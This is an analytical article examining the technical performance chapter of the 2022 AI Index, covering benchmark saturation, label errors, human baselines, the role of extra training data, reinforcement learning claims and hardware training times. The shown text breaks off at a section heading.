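# The technical performance chapter of the 2022 AI Index: benchmark saturation and extra training data

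## What was the chapter, and how did it measure progress?

The AI Index is a yearly report on how many artificial intelligence (AI) papers researchers publish, how much money investors put into the field, which AI laws governments pass and how well the best systems perform. It began within the One Hundred Year Study on AI, and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) now houses it. The 2022 edition's web page, *The 2022 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2022), lists earlier editions from 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021. Stanford HAI released the 2022 edition, the fifth, on 16 March 2022, the date of its announcement, *The 2022 AI Index* (Stanford HAI, 2022). The report's second chapter, "Technical Performance" (pages 47 to 99), tracks the best results that AI systems had reached by about the end of 2021 on more than thirty tests.

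A steering committee directs the Index. In 2022 its co-directors were Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic and the OECD, and Raymond Perrault, of the research institute SRI International. The other members were Erik Brynjolfsson, John Etchemendy, Terah Lyons, James Manyika, Juan Carlos Niebles, Michael Sellitto and Yoav Shoham, the founding director. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) lists eight contributors to the chapter: Clark, Niebles and Shoham from the committee, editor in chief Daniel Zhang, and Nestor Maslej, David Kanter, Deepak Narayanan and Konstantin Savenkov.

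Some of these people had ties to what they were measuring. Kanter came from MLCommons, which runs the MLPerf competition, the source of most of the chapter's hardware figures. Savenkov came from Intento, the startup that supplied a count of commercial translation services. Clark had a post at Anthropic, Manyika at Google, Niebles at Salesforce and Shoham at AI21 Labs, all companies that build AI systems. Most of the scores came from public papers and leaderboards that anyone could check, so these ties matter more where the report interprets the scores.

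### One test, and the terms it illustrates

ImageNet is a database of over 14 million labelled images, created in 2009. In the classification test built on it, a system has to name the main object in an image. Under the "top-1" rule, an answer is correct if the system's most probable label matches the image's label. Under the more lenient "top-5" rule, the right label only has to be among the system's five most probable. A fixed test like this, usually a dataset with a scoring rule, is called a benchmark, and the best published result on it at a given date is called the state of the art. At the end of 2021, the state of the art on ImageNet was 90.88% for top-1 and 99.02% for top-5.

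A human baseline is the score people got on the same test, as measured by the benchmark's makers. For top-5 accuracy on ImageNet it is 94.9%, and machines have been above that line on the chart for years. According to footnotes in the previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), the figure comes from one Stanford graduate student, who practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% of them wrong. With 1,500 images, the sampling error is about one percentage point either way, and testing one person doesn't show how much people differ. The 2021 report calls the result "a very rough baseline". The 2022 chapter shows the same line without the footnote and only cites the original paper in the appendix.

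A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet is a clear example, because at 99% it can rise by at most one more percentage point. A plateau is a run of small yearly gains, and it can happen at any score. Top-5 accuracy plateaued because little room was left. Gains were also shrinking on ActivityNet, a video test where systems must find when an activity starts and stops, but the best score there was only 44.7%, so the slowdown came from the methods and not from a lack of room. The 2022 chapter uses "plateauing" loosely, so the reader has to check how high the scores are each time.

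Even a real plateau can look flatter than it is when accuracy is close to 100%. Between the two editions, the top-5 accuracy record rose from 98.8% to 99.02%, only about a fifth of a percentage point. But the error rate fell from 1.2% to 0.98%, a drop of nearly a fifth. Whether that matters depends on whether the remaining errors reflect something the systems can't do or just noise in the labels, which an accuracy chart can't show.

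Extra training data is data from outside a benchmark's own training set that is used to train a system before or during work on that benchmark. For ImageNet, teams had begun to pretrain their systems on other pictures, such as Instagram photos, before training them on ImageNet itself. The 2022 AI Index therefore has separate lines on many charts for results with and without extra training data. Without it, the record for top-1 accuracy on ImageNet at the end of 2021 was 87.80%, about three points lower than with it.

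### How the staff collected the scores

The appendix to the 2022 report describes the procedure for each benchmark, and most of the descriptions are nearly the same. The staff searched for papers on arXiv, an open repository where AI researchers post their work, often before peer review. They then checked the results against Papers with Code, a public website of benchmark leaderboards. For some benchmarks, such as SuperGLUE (eight English-language tasks averaged into one score) and Cityscapes (labeling street scenes pixel by pixel), they took results directly from the official leaderboard or a yearly challenge.

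They then dated each result by the year in which the paper first appeared on arXiv, but took the score from the paper's most recent version. If a team posted a paper in 2019 with a score of 84% and revised it in 2021 to report 86%, the chart would show 86% in 2019. This makes some progress appear earlier than it happened. The effect is probably small for most papers, though the appendix gives no way to tell.

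The deepfake detection chart dates its scores by a different rule. It begins in 2012, although its benchmark, a collection of manipulated videos called FaceForensics++, came out in 2019. Researchers had run older detection methods on the new videos, and the staff placed each score in the year when someone had introduced the method. The 2012 point is therefore a later measurement of a 2012 technique. Testing every method on the same videos is arguably a better way to compare techniques than the usual one.

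Last, the staff plotted each year's best result and joined the points. The lines are based on few papers; the appendix lists thirteen for ten years of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, with and without extra data. It doesn't show which experiment in a paper produced each number, so some listings are hard to explain. For example, *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, a paper about training on outside data, is listed for top-5 results *without* extra data. Presumably the staff used one of its comparison models.

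The 2021 edition stated stricter rules for ImageNet. Jörg Hellwig and Thomas Collins, who prepared the data, wrote that all results came from the public validation images, because results on the hidden test set were not public. For papers from 2014 onwards, they included only single models, not groups of models voting together, and only scores from one crop of each image. They noted that there were many other ways to report performance. The 2022 appendix gives no such rules for ImageNet, so its data points may mix procedures whose scores can differ by more than a year's progress near the top of the scale.

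### What a line of records can show

A chart made this way shows clearly how well the best published system had done on a particular test, and when. The images and the scoring rule stay fixed, so a drop from four errors in ten attempts in 2012 to one in ten in 2021 is a real improvement in what the best systems could do with such images, though many other questions require other evidence.

A line of record scores can't go down, because it leaves out attempts that failed to beat the record. The best score also tends to rise as more teams try, even if no team has become any better. If scores were independent draws from the same bell curve, the best of 25 would on average be about 1.1 standard deviations above the best of three. The counts of three and 25 come from Kvasir-SEG, a set of images of polyps in the gut. Three papers had tested systems on it before 2020, and 25 did so in 2021. Real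 papers build on each other, so their scores aren't independent, and the calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

Charts of the best results also don't show how the typical system performs. In the 2021 chapter, Lars Kotthoff analyzed programs for the Boolean satisfiability problem, in which a computer looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. He chose the top, median and bottom program from each of five yearly competitions and ran all fifteen on the same 400 problems and the same hardware. The best programs barely changed from 2016 to 2018. In 2019 the whole field improved, and that year's median program beat every earlier winner. A chart of winners alone would have shown the jump but not how widespread it was.

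The score charts also don't show whether a record took one chip or thousands, which is partly why the 2022 chapter has a separate part on hardware.

Performance outside the test is the hardest thing to infer from a benchmark score. By 2020 the best systems had a word error rate of around 2% on LibriSpeech, a benchmark of recorded audiobooks. Stanford HAI's 2021 edition also reported a study in which Koenecke and colleagues tested five large companies' commercial speech-to-text services on recorded interviews. The services made about 19 errors per hundred words for white speakers and 35 for Black speakers. The systems and recordings were different, so the gap between 2% and 35% doesn't measure how much LibriSpeech overstates performance, but a reader who saw only the benchmark chart would not have expected error rates this high.

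In the 2022 chapter, Stanford HAI warned that academic benchmarks may miss much of the progress in recommendation systems because companies keep their improvements to themselves. It also said that chess programs are an incomplete guide to reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward and penalty, because developers build them only to play chess.

### Eight parts, six highlights

| Part | What the staff tracked | Pages |
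|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, image | Classifying and generating images, detecting deepfakes, estimating body poses, outlining objects, recognising faces, answering questions about pictures | 15 |
| Computer vision, video | Recognising activities, detecting objects, commonsense questions about film scenes | 7 |
| Language | Reading comprehension, summaries, inference, sentiment, translation | 12 |
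| Speech | Transcription, recognising speakers | 2 |
| Recommendation | Predicting film preferences and clicks on advertisements | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | Atari games, Procgen, chess | 4 |
| Hardware | Training time, number of chips, training cost | 4 |
| Robotics | A survey of professors on robot-arm prices and AI methods | 2 |

Vision and language take up 34 of these 48 pages, so "technical performance" here mostly means performance on labelled datasets of pictures and text. At the front of the chapter the staff put six highlights:

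- Record scores relied increasingly on extra training data, which in their view favours companies with access to large datasets.
- Researchers were turning to narrower vision tasks, such as outlining polyps in medical images or identifying people in masks.
- Systems had passed the human baseline on basic reading tests but were still just short of it on aNLI, which asks for the most plausible explanation of an event.
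- Reinforcement learning had advanced on Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments with generated levels, and not only on single games such as chess.
- Training an image classifier had become much cheaper and faster since 2018.
- The median price of a robot arm had fallen by almost half since 2017.

The highlights on extra data, training costs and robot arms were also among the eight takeaways for the whole report. Saturation isn't mentioned in any of the six highlights. The one on reading tests comes closest, but it presents scores above the human baseline as an achievement of the systems, with no discussion of whether the tests were still useful. Saturation comes up only in scattered remarks on single benchmarks. On Leeds Sports Poses, for example, a test of locating athletes' joints in photographs, the staff wrote that "we are close to saturating the benchmark" and that harder tests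 would have to follow.

The 2021 chapter had a different emphasis, with two of its five highlights about tests falling behind AI systems. One was that performance was starting to flatten on some of the largest vision benchmarks and that the community needed harder ones. The other was titled "Natural Language Processing (NLP) outruns its evaluation metrics". Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) then made saturation on traditional benchmarks one of the top takeaways of the whole report. The 2022 staff also mentioned the problem often, but they didn't lead with it.

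The 2022 chapter also dropped the 2021 chapter's parts on logical reasoning and on healthcare and biology, its discussion of the language model GPT-3, and its small poll of experts. It added recommendation, reinforcement learning and robotics, along with more language benchmarks. On balance, it had more charts of records and less of the material that could put them in context, such as Kotthoff's comparison of winning and median programs.

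The method also favours old tests, because a chart over time needs a history of results. For that reason, the staff planned in 2021 to wait a couple of years before charting three harder variants of ImageNet, one with confusing scenes, one with corrupted pictures and one with drawings instead of photographs. None of the three has a chart in the 2022 chapter. By the time a benchmark has enough results to chart, researchers have had years to push its scores towards the maximum, so the chapter was almost bound to lag somewhat behind the newest and hardest tests.

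## Which tests were near their limit, and which were not?

By the end of 2021, the best systems had almost no room to improve on some of the chapter's tests but still scored below people on others. For many more tests, the highest achievable score was unknown. The table sorts the main results into these three groups. Where the chapter charts results with and without extra training data, the table gives the better result. A dash means Stanford HAI gave no human baseline.

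| Room left | Benchmark | What the score counts | Best score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | ImageNet, top-5 | Right label among five guesses | 99.02% | 94.90% |
| Little | Leeds Sports Poses | Body joints located correctly | 99.50% | – |
| Little | FaceForensics++ | Altered videos caught, average of four sets | 97.7% | – |
| Little | SuperGLUE | Average over eight language tasks | 91.0 | 89.8 |
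| Little | SQuAD 1.1 | F1: word overlap with the correct answer | 95.72 | 91.20 |
| Little | SQuAD 2.0 | The same, with some unanswerable questions | 93.21 | 89.50 |
| Little | LibriSpeech, Test Clean | Words transcribed wrongly (lower is better) | 1.4% | – |
| Still short | aNLI | Most plausible explanation chosen | 91.87% | 92.90% |
| Still short | Visual Question Answering (VQA) | Open questions about pictures answered correctly | 79.78% | 80.80% |
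| Still short | Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) | Right answer and right reason for it | 72.0 | 85.0 |
| Still short | ReClor, hard set | Law-school entrance questions answered correctly | 69.29% | – |
| Still short | Celeb-DF | AUC: how well a detector ranks fakes above real videos | 76.88 | – |
| Unclear | ActivityNet | Mean average precision: activities found, with few false alarms | 44.67% | – |
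| Unclear | MovieLens 20M | nDCG: how near the top of a list the user's preferred films come | 0.448 | – |
| Unclear | Criteo | AUC: how well a system ranks clicked ads above unclicked ones | 0.813 | – |

Only seven of these fifteen results have a human baseline, so the chapter can't show whether systems were better or worse than people on the other eight.

### Little room left

Leeds Sports Poses is the clearest example of a test near its limit. It has 2,000 photographs of athletes with 14 joints marked in each, and the best system misplaced about one joint in 200. Stanford HAI used a different pose benchmark, MPII, in the next edition.

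On ImageNet, the record top-5 accuracy was 97.90% without extra training data and 99.02% with it. This difference of 1.1 percentage points means that the system with extra data made 98 mistakes per 10,000 images instead of 210, fewer than half as many.

It is less clear whether SuperGLUE was near its limit. Its best score was above the human baseline but nine points below 100, and a test can still separate systems after they pass people. Stanford HAI called for harder language tests mainly because scores had risen so fast since SuperGLUE's release in May 2019. There is stronger evidence that SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, was near its limit, because the records on its two versions rose by only 0.4% and 0.2% in 2021.

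The human baselines on SQuAD may also understate how well people can answer the questions. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the stored one, so a person who answers correctly but adds a word loses marks. Some of the systems' lead of about four points may come from learning how the annotators liked to phrase answers.

Nobody set a new record on LibriSpeech's cleaner recordings in 2021. For the noisier set, Test Other, the chapter's text gives a record error rate of 2.0% but its chart gives 2.5%, and the chapter doesn't explain the difference. Both rates are low, but the 0.5-point gap is larger than many of the yearly gains in the chapter.

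### Do wrong labels lower the ceiling?

If some of ImageNet's labels are wrong, a system that always answers correctly can't score 100%. Estimates of how many are wrong vary a lot. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators examined 10,000 images, and for 150 of them (1.5%) nobody selected the official label as something in the picture.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first estimated that 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong, based on crowd workers' checks of labels that a program had flagged as suspicious. When experts also checked labels that the program had not flagged, they found about 16% of those wrong, which raised the total to around 20%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the validation images and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect.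 A third of the images showed objects from more than one ImageNet class, and 3.8% showed none.

The estimates differ partly because the teams defined errors differently. The 1.5% covers only labels that no annotator accepted, while the larger figures also include labels that some people might accept.

If 12% of the labels are wrong, a system that always named something actually in the picture would score at most 88% under the top-1 rule, because it would never match a wrong label. The record at the end of 2021 was 90.88%, so the system that set it must have matched wrong labels on at least about 3% of the images. This is possible because a system trained on ImageNet can learn the labellers' habits, including the bad ones.

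The same reasoning works for top-5 accuracy. If 3.8% of images contain no ImageNet object, and the best system missed only 0.98% of all images, it must have matched the official label on about three quarters of the images where no label could be right. Having five guesses makes this easier. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) also describes duplicate pictures with different labels. A system with one guess will get at least one of each pair wrong, but with five guesses it can list both labels.

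Wrong labels therefore don't seem to keep the top-5 score much below 100%. But the last percentage point is a poor measure of recognition, since a system might gain it by copying more of the labellers' mistakes.

The decade of progress on ImageNet was still real. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels for the validation images and found that gains on the original labels still tended to come with gains on the new ones, though the link had weakened over time. Recent models' predictions had also begun to match the new labels more often than the original labels did. The paper concluded that the original labels might be near the end of their usefulness, but that ImageNet with better labels could remain useful for years.

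Relabelling can also change comparisons between kinds of systems. Volkov and colleagues found that their labels raised top-1 accuracy by at most 1.2% for models trained in the usual way on labelled images, but by 5–6% for multimodal language models, which take in pictures and text. The old labels had apparently understated accuracy more for models that hadn't learned ImageNet's quirks.

### Harder successors

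When a benchmark stops distinguishing between systems, researchers usually build a harder one. SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, an earlier set of language tasks, after systems had begun to saturate it. SQuAD, released in 2016, was extended instead. Its second version, in 2018, added 50,000 questions that look answerable but aren't. A system that always picks the likeliest phrase from the passage now loses marks, because it must also recognise when the passage contains no answer. By the end of 2021, the record on the second version was only 2.5 points below the record on the first.

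Kinetics is a family of benchmarks made from YouTube clips, in which systems classify activities into 400, 600 or 700 categories. Those added later include playing the oboe and making latte art. One model, released in January 2022, held the records on all three versions, with 89.1%, 89.6% and 82.2% respectively. The score was slightly higher with 600 categories than with 400, so adding categories doesn't always make a test harder.

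Stanford HAI reported that the gap between Kinetics-400 and Kinetics-700 had shrunk from 27.14 points in 2020 to 7.4, and took this as a sign that the easier sets were nearing their limit. But the charted scores for those two sets are 6.9 points apart, and 7.4 is the gap between Kinetics-600 and Kinetics-700. The 2020 figure is also unreliable, because the appendix lists only one paper from that year for Kinetics-700. Much of the old gap may reflect how few strong teams had tried that set.

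Successors can also inherit the faults of the tests they replace. ImageNet-Hard is a set of 10,980 pictures meant to be difficult, half of them from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 36% of these pictures have a wrong label, or 44% after a correction. One way to build a hard test is to collect pictures that existing systems get wrong, but this can also collect mislabelled pictures, because a system that identifies them correctly is marked wrong.

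### Still short of people, or of a good score

aNLI tests abductive reasoning. In the chapter's example, Jenny comes home to a mess, remembers leaving a window open and infers a burglary. The best system scored 1.03 points below people, and Stanford HAI called abductive reasoning "still a challenging linguistic task for AI systems". On VQA the best system was 1.02 points below people, which the chapter describes as "close to the human baseline". That description also fits aNLI, where the gap was almost the same and was closing fast, having been nine points in 2019.

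VQA also shows that 100% isn't always the right score to measure against. People scored only 80.8% on it, presumably because open questions about a picture often have several reasonable answers.

The shortfall on VCR was much larger. A system is shown a scene from a film, picks an answer to a question about it and then picks the reason for that answer. It gets the mark only if both are right, which lowers scores. If the two choices were independent, a system that got 85% of each right would score only 72, which was the record. But people scored 85 on the same double task, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the 13-point gap. Yearly gains were also shrinking, and the staff suggested that further progress might need new techniques. VCR is probably the chapter's best example of a plateau that can't be explained by a lack of room for improvement.

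ReClor tests logical reasoning with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US and Canadian law schools. The best score was 91.82% on its easy questions and 69.29% on its hard ones. Without a human baseline, it's hard to judge the score on the hard questions.

Celeb-DF contains 5,639 deepfakes made from 590 real videos of celebrities. Detectors are scored by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real video. Guessing scores 50 on the chart's scale and perfect ranking scores 100, so the record of 76.88 was only about halfway between them. Stanford HAI wrote that detectors did 20 percentage points worse on Celeb-DF than on FaceForensics++, but FaceForensics++ is scored by accuracy, so the difference between the two scores doesn't mean much. Celeb-DF still looks harder, so deepfake detection was further from solved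 than the FaceForensics++ record suggests.

### Slow gains and unknown ceilings

The best score on ActivityNet had risen from about 18% in 2016 but was still well below 100%. The chapter gives no human score for comparison, and the practical limit may be lower than 100%, since two people might well disagree about exactly when an activity such as making a salad begins.

The practical limit is even harder to guess for Criteo and MovieLens. Whether someone clicks on an advertisement depends on moods and distractions that aren't in the data, so no system can reach a perfect score of 1. The Criteo record rose by only 1.8% between 2016 and 2021, which could mean that methods had stopped improving or that little predictable behaviour was left to capture. According to the chapter, even a gain that small can be worth a lot to an advertising business. The gain on MovieLens since 2018 was 5.2%.

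BLEU, the measure for translation, and ROUGE, the measure for summaries, compare a system's text with one that a person wrote. A good translation in different words scores badly, so a score near 100 isn't a sensible goal. The best BLEU scores were 46.40 for English to French and 35.14 for English to German. These scores come from different reference texts in different languages, so they don't support the staff's conclusion that systems were better at French. The records for summaries were 47.15 on arXiv papers and 48.25 on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. The chapter says progress on these two summarization tests was slowing, but these numbers don't show how near the systems were to the best achievable score.

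The chapter's descriptions of these two summarization sets are probably wrong as well. It gives their sizes as 27,770 and 19,717 papers, but those figures most likely belong to other collections with similar names. The appendix's link for the arXiv set leads to a network of citations between physics papers, and its link for PubMed leads to an article in *AI Magazine*. Neither leads to the 2018 paper by Cohan and colleagues on summarizing long documents, which the appendix lists as a source of scores for both sets. The appendix has a similar error for aNLI, linking to a paper on Adversarial NLI, a different test with almost the same abbreviation. These problems don't change the scores, but the sizes are too doubtful to quote.

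Several other tests had high scores and no human baseline:

- On the two sets of polyp images, the best systems' outlines overlapped with the doctors' by 94.2% and 92.2%. Doctors wouldn't draw identical outlines either, so this may already be close to the limit.
- The best overlap on Cityscapes was 86.2%, and the best score for finding objects in the COCO photographs was 79.5%.
- The record was 93.1% on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and 88.6% on SemEval, which asks what reviewers felt about particular features of a restaurant or laptop.
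- On VoxCeleb, a test of recognising speakers, the best error rate was 0.42%.

### Procgen and the claim of broader thinking

The chapter's most hopeful-sounding claims about general ability concern reinforcement learning, and they rest mostly on Procgen. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen because an agent (a program that learns by acting and collecting rewards) can do well in an ordinary video game by memorising moves. To demonstrate this, they trained agents on levels in a fixed order. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but randomising the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

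In Procgen, an algorithm generates each level's layout, backgrounds and enemies. In the standard setup, an agent practises on 500 levels of a game and then plays levels it has never seen. The score for each game is

(R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin)

where R is the agent's average reward, Rmin is what an agent earns without seeing the screen, and Rmax is roughly the best possible reward. In CoinRun, for instance, Rmin is 5 and Rmax is 10, so an agent that averages 7.5 scores 0.5. The benchmark score is the average over all 16 games.

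Stanford HAI reported a record of 0.64 in November 2021, 128.6% above the 2019 baseline, which implies a baseline of 0.28. The appendix lists only three papers for this trend, one for each year, and they don't all use the same test.

The 2019 and 2021 papers are fairly comparable. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) used the same "hard" difficulty, the same 500 training levels and the same kind of score as Cobbe and colleagues. Its agents did better with much less practice, training on 30 million frames per game compared with 200 million steps in 2019. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) instead used the "easy" difficulty and 200 levels, and reported scores as a percentage of what PPO, a standard learning method, achieved. Its best average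 on unseen levels was 139.7%, which doesn't translate directly into a score between 0 and 1, and the appendix doesn't explain how the staff put it on the chart. The appendix also leaves out the 2020 competition described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), which could have added evidence for the middle of the trend.

The rise from about 0.28 to 0.64 looks real, but only two comparable papers support it. The chapter credits the record to MuZero, an agent from the AI company DeepMind that plans ahead using a learned model of the game. MuZero scored 0.50 on its own and reached 0.64 only when Anand and colleagues also trained it to predict its own future internal representations.

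In its highlights, Stanford HAI linked this progress to future systems that can "learn to think more broadly". The evidence for that is thin. The researchers trained a separate agent for each of the 16 games, so the 0.64 is an average over specialists. Each agent faced new levels, but the rules and goal of its game stayed the same.

Anand and colleagues also ran a test that better fits the word "broadly". In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as pushing or picking up objects. After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded 77.2% of the time on those tasks but only 17.7% of the time on new ones. With ten training tasks, the figures were 97.6% and 26.5%. Further practice on the new tasks helped a lot, and earlier training made this practice somewhat more efficient. But the kind of extra training that had produced the Procgen record gave no clear benefit. The researchers wrote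 that transfer to new tasks "remains a challenge". The chapter took its Procgen record from their paper but doesn't mention the Meta-World results.

### Atari and chess

Atari-57 is a set of 57 old video games, scored so that random play gets 0% and an average person gets 100%. The record at the end of 2021 was about 9,620%, nearly double the previous one. GDI-H3, the system that set it, trained on 200 million frames, while MuZero had used 20 billion. That reduction in training data is impressive, but the score is hard to interpret because it is a mean, and games with no natural upper limit can dominate it. An agent that matched an average person on 56 games and scored 540,000% on the last one would have almost the same average.

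For chess, the chapter compares the top program's Elo rating of 3,581 with world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882 and says the program was 24.3% better. Elo ratings don't work that way. Expected results depend on the difference between two ratings, d, according to the formula

expected share of points = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 699 points above an opponent is expected to take about 98% of the available score. Ratings of 1,000 and 1,243 also differ by 24.3%, but the stronger player is expected to take only about 80%. Adding 1,000 to every rating would change no predictions, yet it would reduce the program's lead over Carlsen from 24% to 18%.

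Even the 98% isn't reliable. The Swedish Computer Chess Association bases its ratings on games between programs, while the International Chess Federation bases Carlsen's on games against people. A rating only compares a player with others in the same pool, so the gap between the two numbers can't be used to predict the result of a match. The best programs were certainly stronger than any human by 2021, but the chapter's figures don't measure by how much. Chess is also an odd measure of reinforcement learning over time, because the chart starts in 1987 and for decades after that the top programs mostly followed rules that people had written by hand.

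## What did records and research cost in data, chips and money?

In the first of the chapter's six highlights, Stanford HAI reported that by 2021, nine state-of-the-art systems "out of the 10 benchmarks in this report" had used extra training data. But the chapter covers about 40 benchmarks, counting each version of a test separately, and never names the ten.

The claim probably comes from the eleven charts that have separate lines for results with and without extra data. These were the best scores on each at the end of 2021:

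| Benchmark | Measure | Without extra data | With extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 | Accuracy | 87.80% | 90.88% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | Accuracy | 97.90% | 99.02% |
| Cityscapes | Overlap with the correct regions | 84.30% | 86.20% |
| COCO | Mean average precision | 77.10% | 79.50% |
| Human3.6M (body joints in three dimensions) | Average error (lower is better) | 22.70 mm | 18.70 mm |
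| English to French | BLEU | 43.95 | 46.40 |
| English to German | BLEU | 31.26 | 35.14 |
| arXiv summaries | ROUGE-1 | 47.15 | 46.74 |
| PubMed summaries | ROUGE-1 | 47.81 | 48.25 |
| LibriSpeech, Test Clean | Word error rate (lower is better) | 1.70% | 1.40% |
| LibriSpeech, Test Other | Word error rate (lower is better) | 3.30% | 2.50% |

Systems trained with extra data lead on ten of the eleven charts, all except arXiv summaries. The two ImageNet charts use the same pictures, and counting them as one benchmark gives nine out of ten. This is a reconstruction, since the staff didn't publish their count. Merging only the ImageNet charts is somewhat arbitrary, because the LibriSpeech and translation charts also come in pairs. Merging all three pairs would give seven out of eight, which is still close to 90%.

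A bigger problem is that the ten benchmarks aren't a random sample of the forty. The staff could draw two lines only where some teams had used outside data and others hadn't. For most of the other benchmarks, the chapter doesn't show whether the record holder used extra data, though many probably did. By 2021, most leading language systems started from a model already trained on huge amounts of text, so the leaders on SuperGLUE and SQuAD likely used extra data too. The distinction hardly applies to Atari and chess, because a program can produce its own training data by playing.

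The highlight also says that top results relied "increasingly" on extra data, but it gives a count only for 2021. The appendix suggests that the practice did spread on some tests. For COCO, Human3.6M and both sets of summaries, the oldest listed papers with extra data date from 2019, at least two years after the first ones without it.

### How much did extra data add?

The gaps vary a lot. On ImageNet's top-1 measure, the system with extra data made about a quarter fewer errors. In English-to-German translation, it led by 3.88 BLEU points. On PubMed it led by 0.44 points, and on arXiv it trailed by about the same amount. The count of nine out of ten doesn't reflect the size of these gaps, and it would have been eight if the PubMed lead had been half a point smaller.

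None of these gaps measures the effect of extra data alone, because different systems set the two records. CoAtNet, from Google, held the top-1 record with extra data. The record without it probably belonged to *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, the only 2021 paper on that list. The two systems also differ in design. The chapter doesn't compare the same system trained with and without extra data, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of the data.

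Some of the labels also look wrong. Neither the chapter nor its appendix defines extra training data, and several papers listed as "without" it appear to have used some:

- SpeechStew is on the "without" lists for both LibriSpeech tests, though its subtitle begins "Simply Mix All Available Speech Recognition Data".
- Two of the English-to-German papers, including one on a system called BiBERT, build on BERT-style language models, which learn from large collections of text before anyone trains them to translate.
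- *Billion-Scale Semi-Supervised Learning for Image Classification* is on the list for top-1 accuracy. ImageNet is far too small to supply a billion pictures, so most of them must have come from elsewhere.

The staff may have taken comparison results from some of these papers, as they presumably did with the paper on weakly supervised pretraining. But SpeechStew is the newest paper on both of its lists, and BiBERT is probably the newest on its list, so they may well be the source of the "without" records. If so, the charts for speech and German translation compare systems trained on some outside data with systems trained on more or different outside data.

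The staff also erred in the other direction. They listed the paper that introduced ResNet, a well-known image classifier, as using extra data for ImageNet, although ResNet's makers trained it on ImageNet alone.

The nine-of-ten claim would still hold if these labels were corrected. Moving SpeechStew and BiBERT to the group that used extra data wouldn't change the overall records, but it would worsen the best results without extra data, so the gaps would grow. The mistakes matter more to anyone who wants to know how well a system could do with only a benchmark's own data.

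### Did the trend favour companies?

Stanford HAI concluded that the trend toward using extra training data "implicitly favors private sector actors with access to vast datasets". The best example is CoAtNet, which set the top-1 record on ImageNet. Google's researchers pretrained it on JFT-3B, an internal collection of about three billion images, over 200 times as many as ImageNet has. Google hadn't released the images, so nobody outside the company could repeat the work.

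The other records are weaker evidence. The chapter names the makers of five systems that set records with extra data. A company helped build each one, but three were collaborations with universities. Microsoft built GLIP, the leader on COCO, with several partners, including UCLA and the University of Washington. MIT worked with Google on the leading system for LibriSpeech's noisier recordings, and the University of Washington worked with the startup Birch AI on the leading system for PubMed.

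Extra training data can be public. The record on LibriSpeech's cleaner recordings probably came from *Pushing the Limits of Semi-Supervised Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020), which used Libri-Light, a public collection of audiobook recordings, as extra data. A university could download the same audio but might not have enough chips to train on it.

Companies also did well without outside data. The masked autoencoders came from Facebook's research lab, and ByteDance worked with Tsinghua University on the Atari record. If companies tend to lead with or without extra data, their advantage may come as much from chips and staff as from datasets. Comparing companies' share of the records with and without extra data would help to settle this, but the chapter doesn't do so. A count of systems that used extra data can't establish the chapter's inference, though it is plausible and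 probably right for ImageNet.

Ben Lorica highlighted the nine-of-ten figure in a commentary on the site Gradient Flow. He repeated the inference, with "large companies" in place of "private sector actors", and didn't ask which ten benchmarks the staff meant. He also wrote that the staff had "tested against" these benchmarks, although they had collected other people's scores.

### Faster training, and more chips

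The MLPerf competition measures how long computer systems take to train a model to a set quality. Its organiser, MLCommons, sets tasks such as classifying images, detecting objects and processing language. Entrants in each task use a common model design, and the shortest time wins. To win, a team therefore needs better chips, more chips or software that makes better use of them.

The best time for image classification fell from 6.2 minutes in the first round, in December 2018, to 0.23 minutes (13.8 seconds) by the end of 2021. The new time was 27 times as fast, a cut of 96%. The highlights give the cut as 94.4%, which would imply a time of about 0.35 minutes. The chapter doesn't explain the difference, but there were two rounds in 2021, so the staff may have used a slower winning time from one of them.

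Training sped up more for image classification than for any other task. The staff wrote that training times had "massively decreased" in virtually every category, but four of the speedups marked on their chart are below 2.5 times, and the smallest is 1.16 times. Some of these tasks had little time to improve, such as speech recognition and image segmentation, which were added to the competition only in 2021.

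Entrants also used many more accelerators, which are chips used mainly for machine learning. The average number in the top systems rose about sevenfold between 2018 and the end of 2021, to 1,785, and the largest system had 4,320. Suppose that seven times as many chips make training exactly seven times as fast. A 27-fold speedup then leaves a factor of about four for better chips and software:

27 / 7 ≈ 3.9

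This split is rough. The sevenfold rise is an average over the top systems in all tasks, and the winners in image classification may have added more chips or fewer. Training speed also usually rises by less than the number of chips, because the chips spend time exchanging results. If that happened here, better chips and software contributed more than a factor of four. The chapter attributes the faster times to "stronger underlying hardware systems", but the chart it cites shows the number of chips, not how fast each one was.

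The average across all entrants rose more slowly, by a factor of 3.5, to 337 chips. Stanford HAI wrote that the gap between the top systems and this average had become nine times larger, referring to the difference in the number of chips, which grew from about 160 to about 1,450. The ratio only doubled, from 2.7 times the average to 5.3 times.

### The $4.59 image classifier

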